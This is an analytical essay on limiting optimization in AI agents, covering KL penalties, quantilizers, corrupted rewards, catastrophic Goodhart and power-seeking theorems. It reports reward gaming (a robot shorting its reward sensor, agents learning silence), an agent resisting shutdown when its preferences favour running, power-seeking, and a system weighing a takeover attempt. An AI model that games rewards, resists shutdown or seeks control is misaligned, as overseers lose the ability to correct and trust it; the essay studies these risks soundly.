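*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, the ideal model gives every action a probability above zero if the original model did. The paper presents this as proof that KL penalties prevent mode collapse, which appears to contradict the claim above. But a probability of one in 10⁴³ satisfies the proof, and nobody would ever see an answer that rare.

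### The two directions of KL

Researchers sometimes hope to avoid collapse by switching from the reverse KL, KL[Q||C], to the forward KL, KL[C||Q], where Q is the agent's distribution and C is the target. They describe the reverse KL as mode seeking and the forward KL as mass covering.

Suppose the target puts 0.49 on A, 0.02 on B and 0.49 on C. The agent can concentrate on A (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) or spread out, with a third on each. The reverse KL penalizes putting probability where the target has little. It is 0.63 for concentrating and 0.68 for spreading, so an agent that minimizes it concentrates. The forward KL penalizes putting little probability where the target has a lot. It is 1.58 for concentrating and 0.32 for spreading, so an agent that minimizes it spreads out.

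This contrast arises only when the agent cannot match the target, because an agent that could choose any distribution would match it exactly under either divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues show in simulations that a single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks behaves as the usual descriptions predict, but a flexible distribution reproduces both peaks under either divergence. They regard large language models as flexible in this sense.

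Reversing the penalty in KL-regularized control does something else, because it changes the target. If the agent maximizes reward minus (1/β) KL[p₀||Q], the best distribution is

Q(y) = p₀(y) / (β(Λ − R(y)))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. With β equal to 1, this would bring the boat to the dock 59 percent of the time instead of 45. With β equal to 10, the forward penalty leaves a 4.5 percent chance of the reeds, while the reverse penalty leaves about two in a hundred million. The forward penalty gives up the default more slowly as β rises, but it also ends in maximization. It doesn't raise the odds of a rare correct answer relative to a common one with the same reward, either.

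### Rewarding every good answer equally

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation or MARA, sets a threshold for a good answer and takes the original model's most probable good answer, z, as an anchor. Every good answer y then receives the reward

R(z) + (1/β)(ln p₀(z) − ln p₀(y))

The reward includes a larger bonus for rarer answers. When the agent reweights p₀(y) by the exponential of β times this reward, p₀(y) cancels, so all good answers become equally probable.

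Rewards above the threshold no longer affect the target, which is close to Simon's idea. But the trained model isn't indifferent among good answers, because it is trained to give each one equally often, even if it favored some of them before training. It resembles the matcher that wants equal shares of four chocolate bars. For tasks without a clear standard of correctness, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch of answers. The threshold then rises as the model improves, so no level of reward counts as good enough for long.

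In their simplest experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce a random number, either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. With an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers in all but one run, usually 1, which the original model favored. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often.

The objective explains why nothing pushes the model toward an even split, but it doesn't fully explain the collapse to one number. With equal rewards, the ideal model would keep the original odds between 1 and 2, so it would still say 2 sometimes. The training process must be part of the reason the model gives only one number, which is even clearer from the runs that ended with only 2.

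The other experiments show smaller effects. On creative questions, a separate reward model gave MARA's two versions average scores of 1.45 and 1.60, compared with 1.32 and 1.28 for two standard methods. Sets of answers from MARA contained an average of 4.1 and 4.6 distinct kinds, compared with 4.0 and 3.9, though each average has a standard error of about 0.25. Every trained model was less varied than the original on a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning. MARA found 6,834 distinct promising molecules in a drug-design task and 5,635 in a second task, compared with 6,569 and 5,433 for the standard method.

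On the project's web page, GX-Chen and colleagues summarize their view as "It's all just distribution matching." That is mathematically correct, but we can infer little from it about how an agent will behave, because the distribution being matched can put nearly all its probability on the best answer.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward pushes a model toward few outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which gives rare outcomes a larger boost. The model should then produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards, and a KL penalty can be used just to keep it near the original model.

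This is matching by a different rule, and it depends on where the reward scale starts. Outcomes with rewards of 1 and 2 should appear in a ratio of 1 to 2. Adding 10 to both rewards changes the ratio to 11 to 12, but it would not change the behavior of an expected utility maximizer or an agent with C proportional to exp(βR).

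## Quantilization and the protection a KL term does not give

A KL penalty limits how far an agent departs from its default on average, so the agent can still make a very rare action common. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule that limits how much more likely the agent can make each action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's *Quantilizers*, describes an agent that picks at random from the top few percent of a base distribution of actions, ranked by expected utility. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person would be to take it.

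### Choosing from the top tenth

Suppose a robot has to clear the weeds from a garden path. Its base distribution p₀ reflects how often human gardeners use each method, and its utility is the length of path it clears in an hour.

| Method | Base probability | Utility | Probability under a quantilizer with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set fire to the garden | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Flame weeder | 0.0499 | 8 | 0.499 |
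| String trimmer | 0.15 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Hoe | 0.30 | 5 | 0 |
| Pulling by hand | 0.50 | 3 | 0 |

The quantilizer goes down the ranking until it has collected a tenth of the base probability. The first two methods provide 0.05, so it takes another 0.05 from the trimmer's 0.15. It then divides these amounts by 0.1 so that they add up to one. Its average utility is 7.0, compared with 4.3 for the gardeners. A maximizer would set fire to the garden every time. With q = 1 the quantilizer copies the gardeners, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the methods they use. (If several actions tie at the cutoff, the designer needs a rule for dividing the remainder. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which includes quantilizers in its analysis of power-seeking, divides it in proportion to base probability.)

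The guarantee follows from the construction. An action above the cutoff has a probability of exactly p₀(a)/q, the action at the cutoff has at most that, and the rest have zero. So for every action

Q(a) ≤ p₀(a)/q

Now let h(a) be some harm that the utility function leaves out. If h is never negative, multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up gives

Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p₀(a) h(a)

With q = 0.1, the robot's expected harm is at most ten times the gardeners'. If a fire does $10,000 of damage and the other methods do none, the expected damage is $1 for the gardeners, $10 for the quantilizer and $10,000 for the maximizer. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which action is harmful or why.

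The quantilizer passes the fifth test, staying near a default, in a stricter sense than the KL controller does. It never takes an action the gardeners never take, and it takes no action more than ten times as often as they do. This keeps it from behaving unusually, but it doesn't preserve the gardeners' usual behavior, because the quantilizer gives up hoeing and pulling by hand, which make up 80 percent of their work.

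A quantilizer also resembles a satisficer, and MIRI presents it as a formal version of one. Raising the utility of a fire from 10 to a million would not change its choices, because only the ranking matters. But its standard is relative to the methods gardeners use, so a method that cleared the whole path would still miss the cutoff if gardeners used something better a tenth of the time.

### What the guarantee assumes

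The base distribution has to be safe enough that the designer could accept 1/q times its average harm. If gardeners cause serious damage on one job in twenty, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could cause it on half of its jobs.

The bound also requires that harm never be negative, because otherwise hidden benefits in the base distribution can conceal hidden harms. Suppose that either kind of fire does $1,000 of damage, and that pulling by hand has an unrecorded benefit of $100 because it spares the wildflowers. For the gardeners these cancel out, since 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.5 × 100. The bound on the quantilizer's expected harm is then ten times zero, which is zero, but the quantilizer loses $500 on average because it uses fire half the time and never pulls by hand.

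Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, corrects the guarantee for such cases. If the average hidden loss under the base is at most k and no action has a hidden benefit above c, the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most

k/q + (1 − q)c/q

which is $900 in this example. If hidden benefits have no upper limit but hidden losses do, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or plain imitation. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

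When the assumptions do hold, no other rule offers a better guarantee. In Taylor's proof, which Carey restates, an adversary knows the agent's strategy and chooses where to put the harm. The adversary puts all of it on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. If that factor is ten, the worst case is ten times the base harm, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 gets at least as much utility for the same worst case. If the agent takes an action with zero base probability, the adversary can make the harm as large as it likes.

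Repeated decisions weaken the protection. A robot that quantilizes separately at each of six steps, with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as it was under the base distribution. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A designer can avoid this compounding by ranking whole plans and quantilizing once, but then needs a trusted distribution over them.

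The limit applies to good actions too. If a plan that would cure a disease has a one-in-a-billion chance of being drawn from the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 selects it with probability at most one in a hundred million.

### The largest ratio and the average ratio

KL divergence is the average of ln(Q/p₀) under Q, and an average can't exceed the largest value. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises no probability more than tenfold, so its KL divergence from the base is at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. But an agent within 2.3 nats of the base can raise some probabilities far more than tenfold.

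Take an event with a base probability of one in a million. The quantilizer keeps it at or below one in 100,000. Now suppose a maximizer values the event far above everything else and has a limit of 2.3 nats. It can raise the event's probability to p, leaving everything else in proportion, as long as

p ln(p/10⁻⁶) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − 10⁻⁶)) ≤ 2.303

For p = 0.2, the left side is 0.2 × 12.21 + 0.8 × (−0.22) = 2.26, which is within the limit. The largest p the limit allows is about 0.203. The event has become about 200,000 times as likely, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 12.2 nats, and it has a weight of only 0.2 in the average. If the event does $1 million of damage, the expected damage is $1 under the base, at most $10 under the quantilizer, and up to about $203,000 under the KL limit.

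Making the event rarer under the base helps surprisingly little:

| Base probability | Highest probability with q = 0.1 | Highest probability within 2.3 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 0.43 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.20 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.09 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁹ | 0.01 |

### Low risk and unlikely outcomes

Risk in active inference has the same weakness. A policy with a risk of 2.3 nats can have a one-in-five chance of an outcome to which C assigns a probability of one in a million, and an agent may choose it if the alternatives score worse.

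With four acceptable outcomes, a matcher accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster for the sake of variety. It will accept a far higher chance if C gives the disaster a probability of one in a million and spreads the rest evenly over ten acceptable outcomes. A policy that leads to the disaster 20 percent of the time, and to each acceptable outcome 8 percent of the time, then has a risk of 2.263, slightly less than the 2.303 of a policy that always produces the same acceptable outcome.

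A designer could add a limit like a quantilizer's and forbid any policy that makes an outcome more than, say, twenty times as likely as it is under C. That would exclude the policy with the 20 percent chance of disaster and allow the one that always produces the same acceptable outcome. But a preference distribution still couldn't replace a trusted base, because it describes which outcomes the designer wants, not which actions are safe. Suppose C covers only whether the path is clear, with 0.99 on "clear". Setting fire to the garden then has a risk of 0.01 nats if it is certain to clear the path. C would count against fire only if the designer had thought to include burned gardens among the outcomes, whereas the gardeners' record counts against it because gardeners hardly ever use it, and nobody had to write down why.

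The gardeners' habits could instead serve as the agent's prior over actions, but reweighting by exp(−G) sets no limit on how much an action's probability can increase. If burning had an expected free energy 10 nats lower than that of every other method, its probability would rise from 0.01 percent to 69 percent.

### When the reward is wrong

Quantilization protects against utility functions that are wrong in a few places. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

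They first prove that no agent can do well without some assumption about the errors in the observed rewards. For every world in which the shower's reward is false, there is another in which the robot observes the same rewards but each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r. The robot's true rewards in the two worlds add up to a constant, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other.

Picking at random helps when there are few corrupt states and many good ones. Suppose the robot can settle in any of 1,000 states. Ten are corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Another 300 have true rewards between 0.7 and 0.99, which the robot observes correctly. A maximizer settles in a corrupt state. A robot that picks at random from the 310 states with an observed reward of at least 0.7 picks a corrupt one 3.2 percent of the time, and its average true reward is at least about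 0.68. The base distribution here is uniform over states, so the designer has to trust, without support from human examples, that corrupt states are rare among all states.

A KL limit does worse when errors can be very large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward in language-model training as the sum of true utility and an error. It examines heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential.

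For example, suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. Errors above 1,000 have a base probability of one in a billion. An agent that raises this to 1 percent increases its average reward by about 15, at a divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead raises the probability of errors above a million to 0.00001, it gains the same 15 at a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. By shifting probability to ever larger errors, the agent can reach any average reward while its divergence from the base approaches zero. With a light tail, where the probability of an error above x is exp(−x), each of these changes would raise the average by about 10, at a divergence of about 10 nats.

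If true utility has a light tail, it ends up no higher than the base model's as the divergence approaches zero. Kwa and his co-authors call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. They prove that such behavior exists within any KL limit, however small, but not that training would find it. They think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training.

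A quantilizer is only partly protected from heavy-tailed error. It picks at random among actions whose reward exceeds a threshold, which Kwa and colleagues suggest as a model of a satisficing agent. They prove that if the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average true utility back to the base level, because the highest-ranked actions are then mostly those with large errors. If the error's tail is light enough and true utility has no upper limit, average true utility instead rises without limit. A small q therefore does not guarantee a good result, but at any fixed q, expected harm is at most 1/q times the base level, whatever the tails.

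In 2024 Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, the larger with seven billion parameters, and found rewards that looked light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring text raised the larger model's reward from an average of 0.33 to 2.24. But the text it found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and increase average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out larger errors. Light tails don't guarantee good results when errors and true utility are related, which Kwa and colleagues consider likely in practice.

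### Staying close to an imitation

The default in a language model's KL penalty is usually another model trained to predict human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that an agent can stay close to such an imitator and still be far from the people it imitates. Suppose the gardeners never set fires, but an imitator that has seen a limited number of jobs gives a fire a probability of 0.01. The gardeners' behavior is then 0.01 nats from the imitator's. A robot that also sets fires 1 percent of the time is zero nats from the imitator but infinitely far from the gardeners.

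An ideal imitator has to assign some probability to such possibilities in new situations. Cohen and his co-authors analyze one that considers every program that could explain its data and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that fits the gardeners' behavior, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, such as the first snowfall, and then maximizes the robot's reward. Both programs fit all the data from before the snowfall equally well. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the imitator gives the second program about a millionth of the first one's weight.

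After the snowfall, the robot could therefore maximize its reward for the rest of its life while staying within 20 ln 2, or 13.9 nats, of the imitator. Under a limit of 2.3 nats, it could still do so with a one-in-five chance, whereas a quantilizer over whole plans with q = 0.1 would keep the chance near one in 100,000. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this protection grows extremely slowly.

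No computer can run their ideal imitator, so they also tested a real language model, Mixtral. They trained agents to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded them for positive sentiment in the student's replies, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. They used much of the budget early to switch to silence, and staying silent was then the likely continuation. Empty turns were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20.

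If an agent with a 10-nat budget adopts a behavior almost every time, the behavior's base probability must be at least about exp(−10), or one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in even one in 22,000 real conversations. Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent. These results come from three agents at each budget, after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat agent that had learned too little. Both budgets are also much looser than the 2.3 nats that correspond to a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Still, that quantilizer couldn't have raised the probability of a one-in-22,000 behavior above one in 2,200.

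Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models put the probability of a fire at 0.01, 0.001 and zero, the imitator puts it at zero. The imitator's probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. As long as the true model is in the set, the agent's KL divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) had shown that events which are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely with such an imitator. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute it, and the agent would still have the weaknesses of a KL limit when the demonstrator very occasionally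 does something harmful.

### Other divergences

Replacing KL with another measure can make the protection weaker or stronger. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give the same event. An agent limited to a distance of 0.1 can add 0.1 to the probability of the worst possible event, even one that is impossible under the base distribution. Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent makes an action more likely only if the action maximizes its reward, so they regard KL as safer.

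Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself where KL averages its logarithm:

χ² = Σ Q(a) × Q(a)/p₀(a) − 1

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a chi-squared divergence of at most 9. An agent constrained only by that limit can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 0.003, which is between the quantilizer's 0.00001 and the 0.20 that KL allows. By a standard inequality, the limit also keeps the average of any quantity from rising by more than three times its standard deviation under the base. The heavy-tailed error with probability 1/x³ has a standard deviation of 0.87, so its average could rise by at most 2.6. If the tail were heavy enough to make the standard deviation infinite, the chi-squared limit would no longer bound the average error.

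Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares. A usual KL penalty compares the actions two agents would take in the same situation, while theirs compares occupancy measures, which describe how often each agent is in each state and takes each action there. A car that always steers slightly further left than the usual driver would takes nearly the same actions, but it soon reaches places where that driver never goes.

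They assume that the designer's reward correlates with the true reward in the situations that a base policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, normally encounters. They prove that optimizing the designer's reward minus their penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. In their traffic simulation, the designer's reward was average speed and the true goal was shorter commutes. They also tested the penalty on simulated pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language-model training. In all four tests, comparing occupancy measures gave better true performance than comparing actions. The chi-squared version was less sensitive to the penalty's weight than the KL version and often performed better. In each test they could measure the true reward, which a designer with a flawed reward function usually can't.

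### Where trusted distributions come from

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is probably safe even if nobody has inspected the apples individually. But someone has to know that the heap is mostly sound, and the overview asks where such trusted distributions come from and how a designer would estimate their expected error. A designer who lowers q accepts more risk to improve performance, and the overview warns that a designer can keep making this trade until the system fails, possibly with no earlier sign of trouble.

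According to *Embedded Agency*, a quantilizer also has no special reason to keep its rule when it modifies itself or builds a successor. MIRI answers that a quantilizer would rarely hand a decision to a maximizer because doing so would be very unlikely under a suitable base distribution, but this again depends on which base distribution is used.

Human demonstrations are the obvious source, and Carey tested them in three computer games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. Reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three games, and the quantilizers got better true scores. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee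 applied.

Carey's quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring demonstrations, so a small q leaves few demonstrations to learn from. The pinball data contained 380 games, and the top 1 percent is about four games. One contributor to a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

Checking that a distribution can be trusted takes even more data than learning from it. If a harm never occurs in n independent demonstrations, a designer can be 95 percent confident only that its probability is below about 3/n. Carey's largest set had 3,835 demonstrations. If none of them contained the harm, a designer could bound its probability at about one in 1,300 under the base distribution and one in 130 under a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Showing that a harm is rarer than one in a million would take about three million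 demonstrations without an occurrence.

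## Whether such agents would seek less power

A modest goal may not be enough protection for a designer who has no trusted distribution of actions. Many AI safety researchers worry about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek resources and freedom from interference because they would all benefit from them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* recounts an example from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, in which a machine that has to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computing equipment to raise its probability of success.

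An agent with a preference distribution might seem less likely to do this, for the following reasons:

1. A goal stated as a distribution can be met. The divergence reaches zero when the predicted distribution equals C, whereas an agent that wants as much money as possible never finishes.
2. An agent that has met its goal has no reason to acquire more resources.
3. An agent that stops acquiring resources is safer for the people who need them.

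### Who argues for it

*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) comes closest to making the whole argument. Wen proposes a system of many agents in which language models store beliefs and preferences as ordinary sentences, so people can read and change them. Each agent passes preferences down to the agents below it, and human values enter at the top. Wen argues that a drive to minimize surprise works like natural risk aversion, whereas reward maximizers can exploit flaws in their rewards. Wen also expects this drive to make the agents corrigible, meaning they cooperate when people correct them or shut them down.

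Corrigibility depends on the preferences in C. Suppose C puts 0.99 on "still running" and 0.01 on "switched off", because the system normally runs. Being switched off then scores 4.6 nats worse than running, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. Wen's planning score also takes the mutual-information form, the expected log preference plus information gain. An agent with this score gets no credit for matching C, so the first premise doesn't describe it. Wen offers arguments and a plan for experiments on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles. Solving these puzzles doesn't require gaining power, so good results would be little evidence about whether the agent would seek it.

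In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Jan Kulveit suggests that a human mind contains many subprograms, each of which tracks one variable, such as hunger or social status, predicts a desirable value for it, and signals an error when the prediction fails. Behavior comes from the interaction of these subprograms, and Kulveit thinks a utility function describes that behavior badly. He adds that a mind made of bounded parts, which interact only with their neighbors and have no preferences about the wider world, may be a viable design from a safety standpoint.

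Kulveit offers no experiments and calls his model a best guess. He also warns that if a training process selects for consistent, utility-like behavior, one part of the agent might take control and eliminate the others. More computing power might also strengthen some parts more than others. A commenter on the essay objects that the point about many parts doesn't depend on active inference, whose own claim is that systems driven by prediction error behave like agents.

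The second premise can also apply to preferences that nobody chose, such as an unintended desire for high scores that training might leave in an AI system. Developers could satiate this desire by guaranteeing the system nearly the full score on every task unless they catch it undermining their control, and adding a small bonus for good work. Suppose the system values a successful attempt to take control at 1, the same as a full score, and a failed attempt at 0. If it normally expects 0.5, it has a reason to try whenever its chance of success is above 50 percent. If the developers guarantee 0.99 and it is 90 percent confident that they will keep their promise, the threshold rises to 89 percent.

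The case for satiation also rests on an untested argument so far, though there is a sketch of how to test it. The system remains a maximizer, and a sufficiently capable one could exceed the threshold. It might put in less effort once it has little left to earn. If it also has a more ambitious goal, that goal would drive its behavior once the easily satisfied one is met. Developers would have to learn the system's preferences, which it might not reveal if it distrusted the developers.

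### Whether the goal stays met

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, regards expected utility maximization as a special case of active inference. This is correct in the sense that a designer can put any utility function over finitely many outcomes into ln C. But then Minsky's machine could also be an active inference agent, so stating a goal as a distribution can't by itself make an agent safe. An argument for safety has to be about the agent's particular preferences and objectives.

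Minsky's machine also had a goal it could meet. It needed one proof, and more computers only made finding it more likely. A matcher whose C gives "proved" a probability of 0.95 would stop building computers earlier, but one whose C gives it 0.999999 would have nearly as much reason to keep building as Minsky's machine.

This problem gets worse over longer periods. Suppose a cabin owner's C gives a warm winter a probability of 0.9999, and one woodpile leaves a 1 percent chance of running out. The risk is then 0.036 nats per winter. A second woodpile would reduce the chance of running out to one in ten thousand and the risk to zero. An owner who values a dollar at 0.1 nats would pay 36 cents for the second woodpile for a single winter. Over a hundred winters, the risks add up to 3.6 nats, and the owner would pay $36.

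One argument is that instrumental convergence is what minimizing expected free energy looks like over a long enough period. The theory doesn't fix how far ahead an agent plans. Over an unlimited future the total expected free energy may be infinite, but the agent can still improve its position by learning to plan further ahead and to carry out its plans more reliably, both of which would help with almost any goal.

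This argument goes too far for a perfect matcher, because zero risk at every step adds up to zero over any period. It is stronger when some mismatch remains, since even a hundredth of a nat per step adds up without limit. Real agents will nearly always have some mismatch. Whether they gather resources to remove it depends on how much C penalizes doing so, and C includes a neighbor's loss of firewood only if the designer put it there.

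### Why settling for less doesn't remove the tendency

An agent that doesn't want power can still tend to choose it, because power gives access to more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a theorem to this effect and illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right he can end up with either a cherry or an apple.

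Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in one of six possible orders. In two of these orders death has the highest utility, so a maximizer goes left. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's in each of these two gives the other four orders, and in all four the maximizer goes right.

Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable when such swaps work in general. Let A be one set of outcomes and B another. A rule is retargetable from A to B in n ways if, for every setting that makes the agent favor A, n rearrangements of that setting make it favor B, and no two of these rearrangements produce the same setting. Each setting that favors A then has n settings of its own that favor B. So among all rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many favor B as favor A. In the game, n is 2, so at least twice as many favor B.

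The proof doesn't require the agent to choose the best outcome. For each rule, the table counts how many of the six orders make it favor each direction. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3, and the quantilizer takes the top half of a uniform base distribution.

| Rule | Favors death | Tie | Favors survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest utility | 2 | 0 | 4 |
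| Choose the lowest utility | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Satisficer | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Choose at random | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The satisficer never favors death. When death is acceptable, exactly one of the other outcomes is acceptable too, so the two directions tie. When death is unacceptable, the satisficer always goes right. The theorem extends to any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options.

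However, the theorem doesn't imply that satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers. Averaged over the six orders, an agent following any rule in the table survives exactly two-thirds of the time, because two of the three outcomes lie to the right. Even an agent that chooses at random has the tendency. The theorem is therefore about how many outcomes are available with and without power, not how much power an agent would take or how hard it would resist being stopped.

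The result for quantilizers also requires the uniform base distribution. Suppose human gardeners stay in their own garden on 98 percent of jobs and enter each of two neighboring gardens on 1 percent. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise each small probability to at most 10 percent, so it stays in its own garden at least 80 percent of the time, and rearranging its utilities can't retarget it. A KL-regularized agent with the same default can be retargeted. If the three gardens have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 nats and β is 1, it favors the neighboring gardens in four of the six ways to assign those utilities.

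Turner and Tadepalli list other cases in which their result isn't concerning. An AI system might share human interests, or its designers might be able to retarget only its immediate actions, not final outcomes. They also expect the tendency to seek power to grow with ability. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player collects items from many rooms, an older learning program called DQN can't find its way out of the first room, so no reward function makes it leave. A program that can explore three more rooms can also reach a sword. It stays in the first room if the key there is worth more than the sword, but swapping the two values makes it leave. By this reasoning, an agent in a 3 × 3 maze may look harmless only because it can't do anything else.

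Some philosophers question whether agents would pursue power just because it would be useful to them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that certain things would help agents achieve many different goals from the claim that agents with many different goals would pursue those things. Discussions often merge the two, but the second doesn't follow from the first. A hiker in a warm hut would have better prospects with a second hut, but may have no reason to look for one. The theorem also counts every rearrangement of a goal once, whereas designers choose preferences for a purpose and could avoid the ones that lead to power-seeking.

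An agent may also care about its own actions, as an active inference agent with a habit does. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that instrumental convergence predicts less about such agents. Without further information, though, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so these agents might still choose power more often than not. The paper also points out that power needn't be rivalrous, since an agent could gain abilities without taking any from people. The argument for catastrophe needs a further step to rule this out.

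### When matching needs more power than maximizing

A matcher doesn't choose by expected utility alone, because its score includes the entropy of its predicted outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli don't discuss such agents, but one of their more general lemmas applies. Its main condition is that relabeling the outcomes in the same way in the agent's preferences and options changes only the labels of the agent's choices. KL divergence meets this condition because it depends on the outcomes' probabilities, not on their names. A standard active inference agent may not meet it, because the ambiguity term penalizes some states regardless of what C contains.

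The entropy term can even strengthen the tendency. Suppose an agent can bring about any outcome in a set S, with any odds it likes, but nothing outside S. It then gets closest to C by giving those outcomes their preferred proportions, and its lowest possible risk is

minimum risk = −ln C(S)

where C(S) is the total preferred probability of the outcomes in S. So a matcher compares the total preference for what it can reach, while an agent with the evidence objective looks for the single best outcome.

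If C puts 0.45 on death, 0.30 on the cherry and 0.25 on the apple in Pac-Man, an agent that maximizes the evidence objective chooses death. The matcher compares −ln 0.45 (0.799) for death with −ln 0.55 (0.598) for the two fruits combined, and goes right toward the fruit because that value is lower, even though death is its favorite single outcome. It would survive in all six ways of assigning these three probabilities to the outcomes, while the maximizer would survive in four.

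The same calculation gives a matcher a reason to acquire resources. Suppose a craftsman's tools can make only a chair, to which C gives a probability of 0.1. A workshop would allow ninety other products, each with a probability of 0.01. Under the evidence objective, the craftsman can already produce the best outcome and gains nothing from the workshop. A matcher's risk would fall from 2.303 nats to zero, so it would pay up to $23 for the workshop at 0.1 nats per dollar. The first premise of the safety argument holds here, because the workshop lets the matcher meet its goal completely. But matching a broad C requires control over many outcomes, and a matcher may want more control than a maximizer with the same C. Its demand for resources is still limited, because a tool for making anything outside C would be worthless to it.

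This preference for wide options resembles empowerment, a measure of an agent's control over its future. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, gives the standard definition, which is the largest mutual information between a sequence of actions A and the later state S that the agent can achieve by varying how it chooses its actions. The mutual information is

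I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

The first term rewards a wide range of reachable states, and the second penalizes unpredictable results. An agent in a corridor with four doors, each of which reliably leads to a different room, has an empowerment of ln 4, or 1.386 nats. If a machine instead sends the agent to a random room regardless of which door the agent picks, the agent's empowerment is zero.

A matcher with even preferences over the four rooms is indifferent between random and reliable doors, because both match C equally well. A matcher values control only when random outcomes don't match C. If C puts 0.7 on one room and 0.1 on each of the others, random doors have a risk of 0.430, and the agent would give something up to have reliable ones. The information bonus in standard active inference isn't empowerment either, because an agent can collect it by watching events that it can't influence.

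Kapelko nevertheless combines curiosity and empowerment in a single function and sorts familiar instrumental goals under the two terms. Resource acquisition and freedom from interference go under empowerment, while self-preservation goes under both. Kapelko concedes that the definition has a weak formal basis and that nobody has a complete list of instrumental goals. The paper describes the fit as empirical, but the evidence is a table of six goals that Kapelko sorted by judgment. Empowerment is also a separate term in the function, so the table doesn't show that an agent minimizing expected free energy would pursue these goals.

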